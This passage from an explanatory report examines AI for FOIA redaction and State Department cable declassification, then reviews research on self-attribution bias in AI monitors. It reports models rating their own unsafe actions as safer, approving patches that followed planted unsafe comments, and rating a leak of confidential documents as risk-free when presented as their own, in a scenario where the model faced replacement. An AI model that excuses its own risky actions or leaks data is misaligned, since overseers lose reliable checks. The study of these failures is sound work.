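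*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, May 2026) tested two language models on 4,502 of these sentences, 1,291 of them deliberative. One model, Qwen3.5 9B, is small enough for an agency to run on its own hardware, which matters because agencies often can't send uncleared documents to an outside company. The other, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is an inexpensive commercial model.

The plain question was whether the sentence would be "considered deliberative under FOIA exemption 5". With only this question, the local model found fewer than half of the deliberative sentences. It did much better when the prompt defined the two parts of the test and included instructions to apply them in order. Its best prompt also included five examples with correct reasoning, chosen from sentences it had previously misclassified in other batches of papers. Gemini did best with the plain question.

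The last two columns of this table follow from the published recall and precision.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Deliberative sentences missed | Other sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the papers | 0.71 | 0.73 | 374 | 339 |
| Local model, plain question | 0.458 | 0.708 | 700 | 244 |
| Local model, steps and examples | 0.800 | 0.542 | 258 | 873 |
| Gemini, plain question | 0.808 | 0.554 | 248 | 840 |

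The best local version caught 116 more deliberative sentences than BERT but also wrongly flagged 534 more non-deliberative ones. Larooij and Graus consider this an improvement because they regard a missed redaction as worse than an unnecessary one. That is reasonable if an official checks each flag, but software that applied the redactions directly would remove 873 sentences that the public is entitled to read. BERT has the higher F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, at 0.72 to 0.65.

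BERT also had an easier test, because its training sentences came from the same files, and sometimes the same documents, as its test sentences. The language models were given at most five examples, always from other batches. On the batch that earlier work had found hardest, BERT's recall was 0.57, compared with 0.754 for the local model with steps and examples. A language model may therefore be the better choice for an office that has no labelled documents of its own.

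Neither result is good enough for unsupervised release. If the local model's misses were spread at random, it would catch every deliberative sentence in only about a third of memos that contain five. The researchers left out a batch in which only 8% of the sentences were deliberative. At the same error rates, the model's precision would fall to about 20% on that batch.

Both models were inexpensive, and Larooij and Graus note that other models could give very different results. A stronger model would probably read the sentences better, but it would still have to match labels that the researchers describe as inherently subjective. It would also need facts from outside the text to make the actual legal decision.

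### Three votes were worse than one

Larooij and Graus tried to make labelling more reliable by calling the same model up to three times. The first call asked the plain question, and the second asked it again with the first answer included. If the two answers differed, a third call included both and produced the final answer. With this method, the local model's recall fell from 0.458 to 0.400.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the fall. Suppose that each vote is independent and has the same chance *p* of recognising any deliberative sentence. A majority of three then recognises it with probability

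3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.458 this gives 0.437, so voting slightly lowers recall for a labeller that misses most of the sentences, though it should raise recall for one that finds most of them. For Gemini, the formula predicts a rise from 0.808 to 0.904, but recall fell to 0.787, most likely because the three calls tended to miss the same sentences.

A more elaborate version hurt performance more. One call worked through the two-part test, a second (the critic) looked for flaws, and a third (the judge) decided between them when they disagreed. Recall for the local model fell from 0.746 without the critic to 0.477 with it. The critic and judge wrongly changed 476 deliberative sentences to non-deliberative and corrected only 129 that the first call had missed, a net loss of 347 that accounts for the whole drop.

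The critic removed 611 false flags, but it and the judge also created 322 new ones, so precision barely changed. Asking a model to find flaws in a label may make it more reluctant to apply the label. An agency that adds a second AI check to a labeller should measure the two together, since the second check can undo correct decisions. In the Virginia study, by contrast, a second review helped because a person and a program made different mistakes.

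### Assistants write like advisers

All these experiments used papers that people wrote in the 1990s. Knowing what the models were responding to helps in judging how the results might carry over to AI outputs. Larooij and Graus compared 268 deliberative sentences that every version of the test had classified correctly with 1,750 non-deliberative ones.

| Feature of the sentence | Deliberative | Non-deliberative |
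|---|---|---|
| First-person words, such as "I" or "we" | 84.7% | 35.2% |
| Modal verbs, such as "could" or "should" | 75.0% | 16.9% |
| Verbs of thinking, such as "believe" | 32.1% | 6.1% |
| At least two kinds of opinion or time marker | 92.2% | 29.7% |

The most common combination in deliberative sentences was a first-person word with a verb that expresses opinion. These sentences were the easy cases, so the pattern is probably weaker in sentences the models disagreed on. The pattern also doesn't prove that the words caused the labels.

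Chat assistants often use the same combination. An assistant comparing two ways of ranking housing repairs might write, "I'd recommend the second option, but you could also consider a pilot," and it would use similar wording to recommend a font. A classifier that relies on such phrases could therefore mark a large share of ordinary AI answers as deliberative, including answers that no official considered. This suggests that too much text would be withheld, but it is an inference because none of these experiments tested AI-written text.

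A labeller could make the opposite error with the official's messages and miss deliberative text. An official who types "Rank them by cost and leave out health" reveals a great deal about their thinking without using a first-person word or a verb of opinion. The Clinton papers contain similar deliberative sentences, such as an instruction to give one agency "all primary civil authority" over a matter. A labeller might withhold the assistant's polite suggestions and release the official's blunt instructions, which is nearly the reverse of what the privilege is for.

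An agency could check for both errors with a few hundred sentences from its own chats. Officials who know the privilege would label the sentences, and the agency would calculate the labeller's recall and precision separately for prompts and answers. It could also rewrite the assistant's answers in an impersonal style, keeping the content the same, and run the labeller again. If many labels changed, the labeller would be responding to tone.

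### Whether a chatbot can deliberate

The deliberative process privilege protects deliberation within government, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's text can be part of that. Even a system that interpreted every sentence correctly would face this unsettled legal question. As of mid-September 2026, no court had published a decision on officials' AI chats under the federal act or a state equivalent, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), an article by the lawyer Steve Zansberg.

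Public bodies have differed on whether to release AI chats. The Texas Department of Transportation released many of its employees' ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) cited the deliberative process privilege when it refused to give Democracy Forward, a non-profit legal organisation, the prompts and answers HUD had used in making policy. Colorado Springs refused to give a television station its mayor's chats, partly on similar grounds under state law. EPIC's Enid Zhou predicted in 2024 that agencies might use the privilege this way, and said they already abused it.

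The main argument against withholding is that the privilege exists to protect candour, and a chatbot doesn't need that protection. Officials might hold back if they expected their advice to be published, but a chatbot does not fear publicity. John Davisson, also of EPIC, therefore argues that computers are not entitled to candour and that deliberation between a person and a chatbot does not qualify for the privilege. Zansberg adds that the public is entitled to know what shaped a chatbot's answer, just as it is entitled to know which people contributed to a policy.

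Requesters could also argue that exchanges with a chatbot are not internal documents, as Exemption 5 requires. Communications with an outside source generally don't count as internal, and many chatbots run on a company's servers. An agency could answer that it uses the chatbot as a tool, like a word processor, and that nobody at the company takes part in the discussion. Courts would have to decide which description is right.

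Agencies have a stronger argument about what the records would reveal. An official may need several prompts to work through a problem, and the sequence can show which options the official considered and rejected. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, considers much of this process deliberative from a technical point of view. In 2018, a court accepted similar reasoning about talking points, finding that comparing them with an official's actual remarks could expose the agency's deliberations. Another court replied the same year that such reasoning "proves too much" because it would exempt many important public statements from disclosure.

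Besides protecting candour, the deliberative process privilege is meant to prevent public confusion and premature disclosure of policies. These purposes apply to the assistant's words as well as the user's. An AI-written draft of an abandoned policy could mislead the public as much as a junior official's draft, and releasing either too early could do the same harm.

It may therefore make more sense to assess the parts of a chat separately than as a whole. An official's prompt that sets out a tentative view looks much like an ordinary internal memo. A table of repair costs that the official pasted in is factual. It is less clear whether the assistant's recommendation qualifies. To withhold it, the agency would also have to explain what harm it foresees from release, which would be easier if the recommendation showed what the official had been thinking. HUD's recorded reasons for withholding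 some documents included "deliberative AI input" and "draft of AI prompt", which describe the technology without identifying any harm.

The federal test for records makes the dispute more important. Under the National Archives' memorandum, an answer is probably not a record if nobody acts on it, but probably is one if an official uses it to reach a decision. That use also helps the agency argue that the answer was part of its deliberations. If courts accept the argument broadly, requesters might get neither the answers that officials ignored nor the ones that influenced them. The main exception would be reasoning that an agency expressly adopted as its own.

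Until a court decides, whoever writes the instructions for a labeller has to choose between the government's position that AI recommendations are deliberative and the critics' position that they are ordinary text. The labeller would then apply that choice to every chat. An agency could avoid deciding by default by having the labeller mark such passages as legally unsettled and send them to a lawyer.

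### An AI agent for every request

Pressure to automate these decisions is growing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of federal requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025. *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) reports that agencies received more than 1.5 million requests in 2024, and that 18.6% of agencies told the National Archives they used some form of AI to process requests. Most of this AI was litigation software for tasks such as removing duplicates and blacking out Social Security numbers.

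They propose giving every request its own AI agent, which they call a FOIA AI Liaison. They present this as speculation about the coming decades and knew of no agency that was using such agents in the process. For a large request, the agent would work roughly as follows:

1. It asks the requester what they want, identifies the offices likely to have it, and agrees on a date range and whose files to search.
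2. It searches the agency's systems and reports how much it has found, so that the requester can narrow the request.
3. It checks the documents for exempt material and judges whether release would cause foreseeable harm.
4. It shows the requester a sample with redactions and explains them. If the requester objects, it can produce further samples.
5. It issues a final decision that describes the search, the reasons for withholding and the right to appeal.

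The samples would let requesters object earlier than they usually can now. Requesters still couldn't see the disputed text, so they would depend heavily on the agent's explanation. Baron and Wilczek call explanations a core design requirement, but in the 2023 test, which Baron co-wrote, ChatGPT produced plausible explanations for wrong labels. An independent official who could read the redacted text would be a better check on the agent than a fuller explanation to the requester.

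Baron and Wilczek consider judging foreseeable harm one of the hardest steps, because the agent would need to know a great deal about the agency and current events. They write that this may be beyond today's AI, though perhaps not for long. They also say that no current software finds exempt material well enough to make human quality control unnecessary, and that each agency must weigh the risk of letting an agent make final decisions.

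The paper predicts that people will stop checking every document because the delays will come to seem riskier than relying on the agents. People will instead move to what the paper calls a "meta" loop, in which they validate and audit the process as a whole. The paper also points out that requesters can't see how the present system works either, since agencies often explain their searches and redactions poorly. That is a fair criticism of human review, but it doesn't settle how accurate an agent would have to be, and the paper sets no minimum recall or precision.

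The audits should include a random sample of redacted passages for an independent lawyer to label blind, because wrongful release attracts more complaints than wrongful withholding.

The proposal would eventually create a direct case of self-labelling. Baron and Wilczek expect AI agents' interaction logs to become agency records that people can request. A log might show that an agent had weighed the possible harm of releasing a paragraph and decided to withhold it. If someone requested that log, the agent handling the request might have to decide whether its own earlier reasoning was deliberative.

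## The US State Department's declassification model

Since 2023, the US State Department has used a system to help decide which old diplomatic cables can be declassified. It is simpler than an AI agent for every information request, which is still only a proposal. Cables are formal messages between Washington and US embassies and consulates. Under Executive Order 13526, classified records of permanent value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless the agency finds grounds to exempt them, which keeps them secret for longer. This is separate labelling, because diplomats wrote the cables, and it is in routine use rather than in a trial.

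### One score and two cut-offs

State Department reviewers used to read about 100,000 cables a year one at a time, and they declassified 98% to 99% of them. Eric Stein, then in charge of the department's records, gave these figures at a public meeting recorded in the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). He had begun to wonder why the department put so much labour into finding so few exemptions. Jeffery Charlston, the head of the review programme, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that the yearly load was due to exceed 650,000 cables by 2030.

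In a pilot from October 2022 to January 2023, five data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. They tested it on cables from 1997, which people had also reviewed. The first attempts matched the reviewers only 50% to 60% of the time. For the 1998 cables, the team added the 1997 decisions to the training data.

The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified, and a score near 1 means that it resembles those they exempted. According to the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), the test used these cut-offs:

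- below 0.01, declassify
- above 0.90, exempt
- anything between, send to a person.

The model's scores only roughly match the probability that reviewers would exempt a cable. Reviewers had exempted 0.7% of the cables that scored below 0.01, which is about right, but only 81% of those that scored above 0.90, when accurate probabilities would mean at least 90%. An office that uses such scores should therefore check the results in each score band before it sets a cut-off.

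Human reviewers read every uncertain cable, check every exemption, sample the cables marked for declassification and watch for new topics. In March 2023 they labelled a sample of 1998 cables to train the model on topics that were new that year or had become sensitive since. The model then sorted all 121,536 cables from 1998 in about 20 minutes. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) describe what followed in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*.

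| | First run | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "declassify" | 60% | 91% |
| Marked "exempt" | 1% | 1% |
| Left to people | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with "declassify" | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers agreed with "exempt" | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

In the end, people decided 20% of the cables and the department accepted the model's answer for the other 80%.

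### From pilot to routine use

The best-known accuracy figure comes from Stein, who said on 5 October 2023 that the model was 97% as accurate as people, according to Federal News Network. He said it cost about $400,000 to develop and train, or roughly $4 for each 1998 cable that people did not have to read. He also called the system "fully operationalized". The department had released the first cables reviewed this way, which dated from 1997, in September 2023.

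On 24 June 2024 Timothy Kootz, another State Department official, presented the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). *AI Pilot Results* reported an 80% cut in the volume people had to review and 450,000 cables "reviewed by AI". That total probably includes the more than 300,000 cables used to train and test the model, because the 1998 review covered only 121,536. The 80% figure may overstate the time saved, since the cables left for people to review are the difficult ones.

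The State Department's March 2025 *Chief FOIA Officer Report* says the department used the model on the 1999 cables in 2024. It still calls the project a "pilot program" and says the department is exploring extending it to other records. The department does not appear to have published accuracy figures for the 1999 cables or those from any later year.

Outside scrutiny of the model has been limited. In January 2025 Dillon Bergin requested all internal audits and safety assessments of it (Bergin, *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*). The department later closed the request, and no audit appears to have become public. The department had regularly updated a committee of outside historians on its review work, but it cancelled the committee's September and December 2025 meetings, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025).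 As of September 2026 the Justice Department had issued no guidance on using AI in freedom of information work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### What 97% agreement can hide

Officials have given several accuracy figures. The department's 2023 annual report put agreement with human reviewers at 97% to 99%. That September its chief data scientist, Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, said it was around 96%. These figures mean little without the share of cables that reviewers had exempted, which the department's slides give as 3.47% for 1997. A program that declassified everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 96.53% of that year's cables.

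If the model agreed with reviewers on 97% of the 78,023 test cables, they would disagree on about 2,340. The model could then have missed anywhere from none of the exempt cables, if every disagreement was over a harmless cable it marked to stay secret, to 86% of them, if every disagreement was over an exempt cable it marked for declassification.

The slides contain enough detail to work out what actually happened. The figures marked "about" follow from the published share of exempt cables.

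| 1997 test | Reviewers had exempted | Reviewers had declassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: declassify | 346 | 48,361 | 48,707 |
| Left to people | about 1,640 | about 26,790 | 28,433 |
| Model: exempt | 719 | 164 | 883 |
| Total | about 2,710 | about 75,320 | 78,023 |

The model would have declassified 346 of the exempt cables, or 13%. It correctly identified 27% as exempt and left the remaining 61% to human reviewers. The department reports 98.97% accuracy on the cables the model decided, about one percentage point better than the 97.9% that declassifying all of those cables would have scored. The department's own comparison is with 96.53%, the score for declassifying every cable, including the hard ones the model left to reviewers.

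The model's confident decisions leaned toward disclosure. They exempted 0.2% of the cables that reviewers had declassified, but declassified 13% of those that reviewers had exempted. Charlston describes the model as overprotective by design, because 19% of its exemptions were wrong. However, the protection comes from the middle band, which sends more than a third of all cables to a person.

Results from live use are similar. Reviewers disagreed with about ten of the 2,037 declassifications they checked in the second round for 1998. If the error rate was the same across the roughly 97,000 cables that the department accepted from the model, reviewers would have exempted nearly 500 of them. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be from about 230 to 880. People exempted about 2,400 cables that year, so the model may have let through roughly one in six of the sensitive ones. Not all of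 these would reach the public, because the department also screens cables for privacy and other protected information before it posts them.

Not every disagreement is the model's mistake. David Kirby, who manages the department's electronic archive, said that reviewers who looked again at the 1997 conflicts sided with the model in many cases. Stein said some of the disagreements came from faults in the data. Both explanations are plausible, but neither official gave a number. The second review apparently wasn't blind, since staff presented the cables to reviewers as conflicts with the model. It also could not reveal cables that the model and the first reviewer had both got wrong.

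At the 2023 meeting, Jason Baron, who labelled the Clinton papers, pointed out that a 2% error rate on a million documents means 20,000 errors. He asked what the department would do when one of them put a classified document on the front page. Stein admitted he had no great answer. He listed the checks, noted that people make mistakes too, and asked whether the alternative was to release nothing. That is a reasonable defence of accepting some errors, but deciding how many to accept requires knowing the number of sensitive cables released, which an agreement rate does not measure.

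### Why cables are easier than chats

The department chose cables because they suit this kind of software unusually well. It now also has a large supply of text that suits the software much less well. According to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, the department has trained about 55,000 people to use generative AI, and staff across the department use its own assistant, StateChat.

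| | A cable from 1998 | An AI conversation from this morning |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Standard headers, tags and captions | Free text, often with pasted material |
| Metadata | Sending post, subject and date in known fields | User and time, but perhaps not the purpose |
| Age | 25 years, so most of the consequences are known | Hours, so the decision it concerns may still be open |
| Past decisions | More than 300,000 | Few or none |
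| Label needed | One of two, usually for the whole cable | A retention class, plus a disclosure decision for each passage |

Even with cables, staff had to clean up inconsistent embassy and consulate names, and the model was poor at recognising cables that another agency needed to review, partly because it had few examples of them. Stein expected the model to fail on an email with two or three different attachments.

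An organisation could give its AI conversations some of these advantages by having the platform record the user's office and the purpose of each chat in fixed fields. Past decisions are harder to supply, because at the 1997 rate of exemption, staff would have to label nearly 29,000 randomly chosen chats to collect 1,000 sensitive examples. Even a language model that works from written instructions would need labelled chats for testing.

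Cables are easier to label than new conversations because of their age. After 25 years, much of what made a cable sensitive, such as a source's safety or a negotiating position, has faded or become public. A labeller working on the day of a conversation has to predict whether the same will happen. The department could wait before labelling a chat for release, as it does with cables, but a requester may ask for the chat the following week.

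### Learning the reviewers' habits

Stein said the project "assumed" that the earlier reviews were perfect, and acknowledged that this was a risk. Software can learn well from labels with scattered mistakes, as the Virginia study showed, because the mistakes follow no consistent pattern. But if most reviewers share a habit, the model will learn it as though it were the rule.

Suppose the guidance justifies exempting 20 of every 100 cables about a certain ally, but cautious reviewers exempt 40. A model that copies the reviewers will match their decisions more often than one that follows the guidance. If people with the same habit then check the model's exemptions, they will approve all 40. Agreement and approval rates will both be high, even though 20 cables that should have been released are withheld from historians.

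Reviewers exempted 3.47% of the 1997 cables, so a habit of withholding documents unnecessarily could have affected at most that share. But those few cables may be the ones historians most want to read. The same habit could do more damage in freedom of information work, where agencies withhold far more. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, raised the concern that AI might lead agencies to withhold even more.

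It can be hard to tell whether reviewers' past decisions reflect the rules or only habit, as the second round of checks on the 1998 cables shows. Reviewers wanted to declassify about 170 of the 405 cables that the model had marked exempt. Stehle and colleagues attribute this to reviewers misreading the guidance, and say that the department resolved it by reinforcing the policy. If so, the disagreement with the model exposed a human mistake. But the numbers would have been the same if the new reviewers had rightly become more willing to declassify than their predecessors, in which case reinforcing the policy would have restored the old habit.

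Policy can also change after a model is trained. On 8 June 2026 the department expanded a waiver that lets other agencies release some of its older information without asking it first (Powers 2026, *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*). The waiver does not govern the cable review, but it suggests that the department now worries less about some information from 2006 and earlier. A model trained on decisions from 2020 and 2021 would keep applying the older standard until staff retrained it on newer decisions.

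Soon after the pilot became public, the National Security Archive, a private research group that often requests government records, published *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023). The group asked whether the AI only searched for records or also redacted them, and whether the model had learned from agencies' first decisions or from those that had survived appeals and lawsuits. The choice of training decisions matters, the group argued, because agencies release more on appeal about a third of the time, and an independent interagency panel overrules their declassification decisions 70% of the time. Those rates cover only decisions that someone chose to contest, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower.

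Stein answered most of this at the September 2023 meeting. The department's experiments with freedom of information requests covered searching, grouping similar requests and improving its website, and he said the technology was not yet ready to apply redactions. When the group's Lauren Harper asked whether those experiments involved training on contested records, he said they did not yet, but called it a great idea. The department had trained its declassification model on routine cable reviews, so the model's examples were also mostly first decisions. The department does not appear to have reported any training on overturned decisions since then.

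Overturned decisions might be more useful for testing the model than for training it, because they are too few and too unusual to represent ordinary cables. The department could take cables it had withheld and later had to release, remove them from the training data, and count how many the model would still exempt. A high number would be evidence that the model had learned the reviewers' caution along with their judgement.

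## An experiment on models judging their own actions

The State Department's model scored cables that diplomats had written 25 years earlier. An AI system that labels its own outputs has to judge text it has just produced, and the tests so far could not show whether that changes the labels. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by asking language models to rate the correctness or risk of actions and varying how the conversation presented each action. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when the conversation presented it as their own, a tendency the researchers call self-attribution bias.

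### One action in three formats

A conversation with a chat assistant consists of turns. The user's turns contain what the user sends, and the assistant's turns contain what the model writes. Khullar and colleagues used three formats:

- **Same turn.** The model writes something, such as a software patch, and rates it in the same answer.
- **Later turn.** The patch appears in one of the model's earlier answers, and the user then asks for a rating.
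- **Fresh context.** A new conversation starts with a user's message that contains the patch and asks for a rating. Nothing in the layout implies that the model wrote it.

The first two formats correspond to self-labelling. A chat assistant could end each answer with a retention class, or the platform could ask the assistant for one when the official has finished. The third format corresponds to separate labelling by the same model.

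The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the paper's own list has eleven), the newest from August 2025. These were the main tasks:

| Task | What happened | What the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | The model wrote patches for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve | How likely the patch was to be correct |
| Code risk | The model wrote patches from files in which the researchers had planted comments asking for unsafe code | The security risk, and whether to approve the patch |
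| Confidential emails | The model handled a company's email, faced replacement, and could forward secret documents to outsiders | The risk of its action |
| Computer use | The researchers supplied 200 scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails | The risk of the action |

Of these, only code correctness has an answer key that doesn't depend on opinion, because each patch either passes or fails the software's own tests. For code risk, the researchers kept only the patches that had followed the planted instructions, so all of them were unsafe.

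### Why the action has to stay the same

Earlier research mostly studied self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of other models or people. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that three models could distinguish their own text from other text more often than chance. As training made models better at recognising their own text, their self-preference rose too.

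Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation. Models rated text with low perplexity, which is text they can easily predict, higher than people did, regardless of who wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, so self-preference could be a preference for familiar wording. The model's answers might also be better than the alternatives.

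Khullar and colleagues ruled out both explanations by comparing an action with itself. Let *r*(*a*, *c*) be the rating that a model gives to action *a* in context *c*. A typical self-preference study measures

*r*(own, fresh) − *r*(other's, fresh),

which mixes bias with differences in style and quality. The new experiment instead measures

*r*(own, assistant's turn) − *r*(own, fresh).

The wording and quality of the action are the same in both terms, so they cancel out. (For risk ratings, the bias makes this difference negative.)

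Models might still rate any material more harshly when it appears in a user's message. To check this, the researchers put patches written by other models into the assistant's turn, as if the rating model had written them. If placement alone caused the difference in ratings, the difference would have been just as large for these patches, but it was usually much smaller and sometimes disappeared.

The experiment doesn't show exactly what causes the remaining effect. A reader of the researchers' summary, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, asked how much came from the process that led up to the action and how much from having the action's text in the conversation twice. This matters for records because an AI system would also use the lead-up to an answer to work out the answer's retention class.

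### Incorrect patches gained the most

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

| Format | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
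| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

Self-attribution raised the ratings of incorrect patches more than those of correct ones, so the ratings separated the two less well. A developer cannot restore that separation by changing the pass mark. Raising the pass mark by two points would have fixed the problem if every rating had risen by two points, because the order of the patches would have stayed the same.

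A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 may sound modest, but it can greatly reduce recall. Suppose that the ratings of correct and incorrect patches each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that a developer will accept false alarms on 5% of correct patches. The share of incorrect patches caught is then

recall = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Recall is 95% at an AUROC of 0.99, 63% at 0.92 and 54% at 0.89. The real ratings will not fit this assumption exactly, so these figures only illustrate the size of the loss.

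In one of the code-risk tests, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. The most extreme changes came in the email scenario, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated its disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as the model's own action. Equally large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

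An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a smaller average effect. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

The bias did not appear in every combination of model and task. It was weakest on essays that the rating models had not written. On average, three models rated essays as less harmful when the layout presented the essays as their own, and seven rated them as more harmful. An organisation therefore can't assume that a particular model has this bias, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

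### Why ordinary tests can miss it

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by another model, its AUROC was 0.99, even when the layout presented the patches as its own. A developer who tested a self-monitoring system only on other authors' patches would have expected nearly perfect separation and seen the bias only after the system began rating its own work.

Likewise, a company could truthfully report high accuracy in classifying records such as the Clinton papers or the diplomatic cables without knowing how its chat assistant would label its own answers. To detect this bias, the company would have to test the assistant on its own outputs and request the labels in the same way as in daily use.

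Khullar and colleagues also varied how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of code. More reasoning reduced the bias in some cases, but not consistently. The researchers think the reductions may have occurred because long reasoning makes the interaction less like the one in which the model originally acted.

### Telling a model that it is the author

An organisation probably can't prevent the bias by telling the labeller that someone else wrote the text, because Khullar and colleagues found that such statements had little effect. They presented unsafe patches in a fresh context and said that the rating model had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point across these conditions, on a ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the assistant's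 own turn.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full three-format experiment on models released in 2026, but two later sources test stated authorship on newer models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, which removed differences in writing style, and then rated one another's choices. The models did not favour their own choices overall once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

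Adding a label changed the result. Calling a set of ingredients "your own selection" instead of attributing it to another language model raised the average rating by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had chosen it. Ratings rose for all ten judges. In a second test, on research proposals, the label raised overall ratings by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility ratings.

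Anthropic tests its models by asking them to grade records of unacceptable AI behaviour, such as misleading a user. It tells the model that the record came from either Claude or another company's model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports no significant difference in grades between the two cases. The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a clear but small leniency towards Claude, of 0.1 points out of ten. Claude Opus 4.7 had earlier shown a similar tendency.

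These results conflict less than they seem to. Telling a model who took an action can change its ratings, but only by a few per cent of the scale, which is within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues observed. The results don't show whether newer models are still much more lenient when the action is in their own turn. A chat assistant that labels its answers would be judging its own turn, so a good score on Anthropic's test would not be enough to approve it for this use.

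### A fresh context does not remove self-preference

Requesting the label in a new conversation removes the cue that the model has just acted. But if the same model does the labelling, it may still rate its own text too favourably or repeat the assumptions behind it.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied self-preference in mathematics, factual questions and code, where a correct answer exists. The researchers presented answers anonymously and separated legitimate self-preference, in which a model favours its own correct answer, from harmful self-preference, in which it favours its own wrong answer over a correct one. Stronger models favoured themselves more, mostly because their answers were better. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weaker model to prefer its wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of such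 cases in mathematics.

A model can have a good overall record as a judge and still be poor at detecting its own errors. Suppose it is right on 95% of questions where exactly one of two answers is correct. If it favours its own answer every time it is right and 86% of the time it is wrong, about 96% of its self-favouring decisions are correct. But it still misses 86% of its own errors, which are the cases for which an organisation wants a second check.

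Unlike Khullar and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced the bias, probably because the tasks differed. A judge comparing two answers to a mathematics problem can use the extra reasoning to solve it, but no calculation settles how risky an email was. Labelling an output "transitory" or "evidence of a decision" seems closer to judging the email's risk.

Some newer models still favour their own answers when they aren't told who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced this gap by about 0.09 positions. The preference persisted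 with and without written scoring criteria, so giving a labeller written definitions of retention classes may not remove it either.

Other recent tests found no such preference. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), frontier models were no more optimistic about their own research ideas than other models were. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference among models for their own text, only a shared preference for model-written text. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-examined earlier findings by comparing each judge's votes for itself with its votes for other models on questions the judge had failed. Only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant. The size of self-preference seems to depend heavily on the task and on how researchers measure it, and nobody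 has measured it for records labels.

An organisation that wants a more independent labeller should probably choose one from another developer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges with human ones and found that models often favoured related models too. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 percentage points more than people and unrelated AI judges did.

### Errors that a model leaves uncorrected

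A labeller must also notice mistakes in the text, such as a draft that wrongly treats a tenant's medical detail as public. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either into a user's message or into the model's own answer and measured how often the model still reached the correct result. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − *P*(correct | error in own answer) / *P*(correct | error in user's message).

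The average blind spot across 14 models not designed for extended reasoning was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message recovers from only about 28 of the same errors in its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot of 41.4%.

The models often could have corrected the error but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training examples that rarely show a model correcting itself, and additional training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Developers may therefore be able to reduce this weakness, which is another reason to test current models.

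Tsui's other result is less encouraging about using a fresh context. The model may never have made the inserted errors itself. When a user's message contained errors that models had actually made, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of the rest may come from gaps in the model's knowledge, which a new conversation with the same model doesn't fill.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of a fresh context more directly, by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors.

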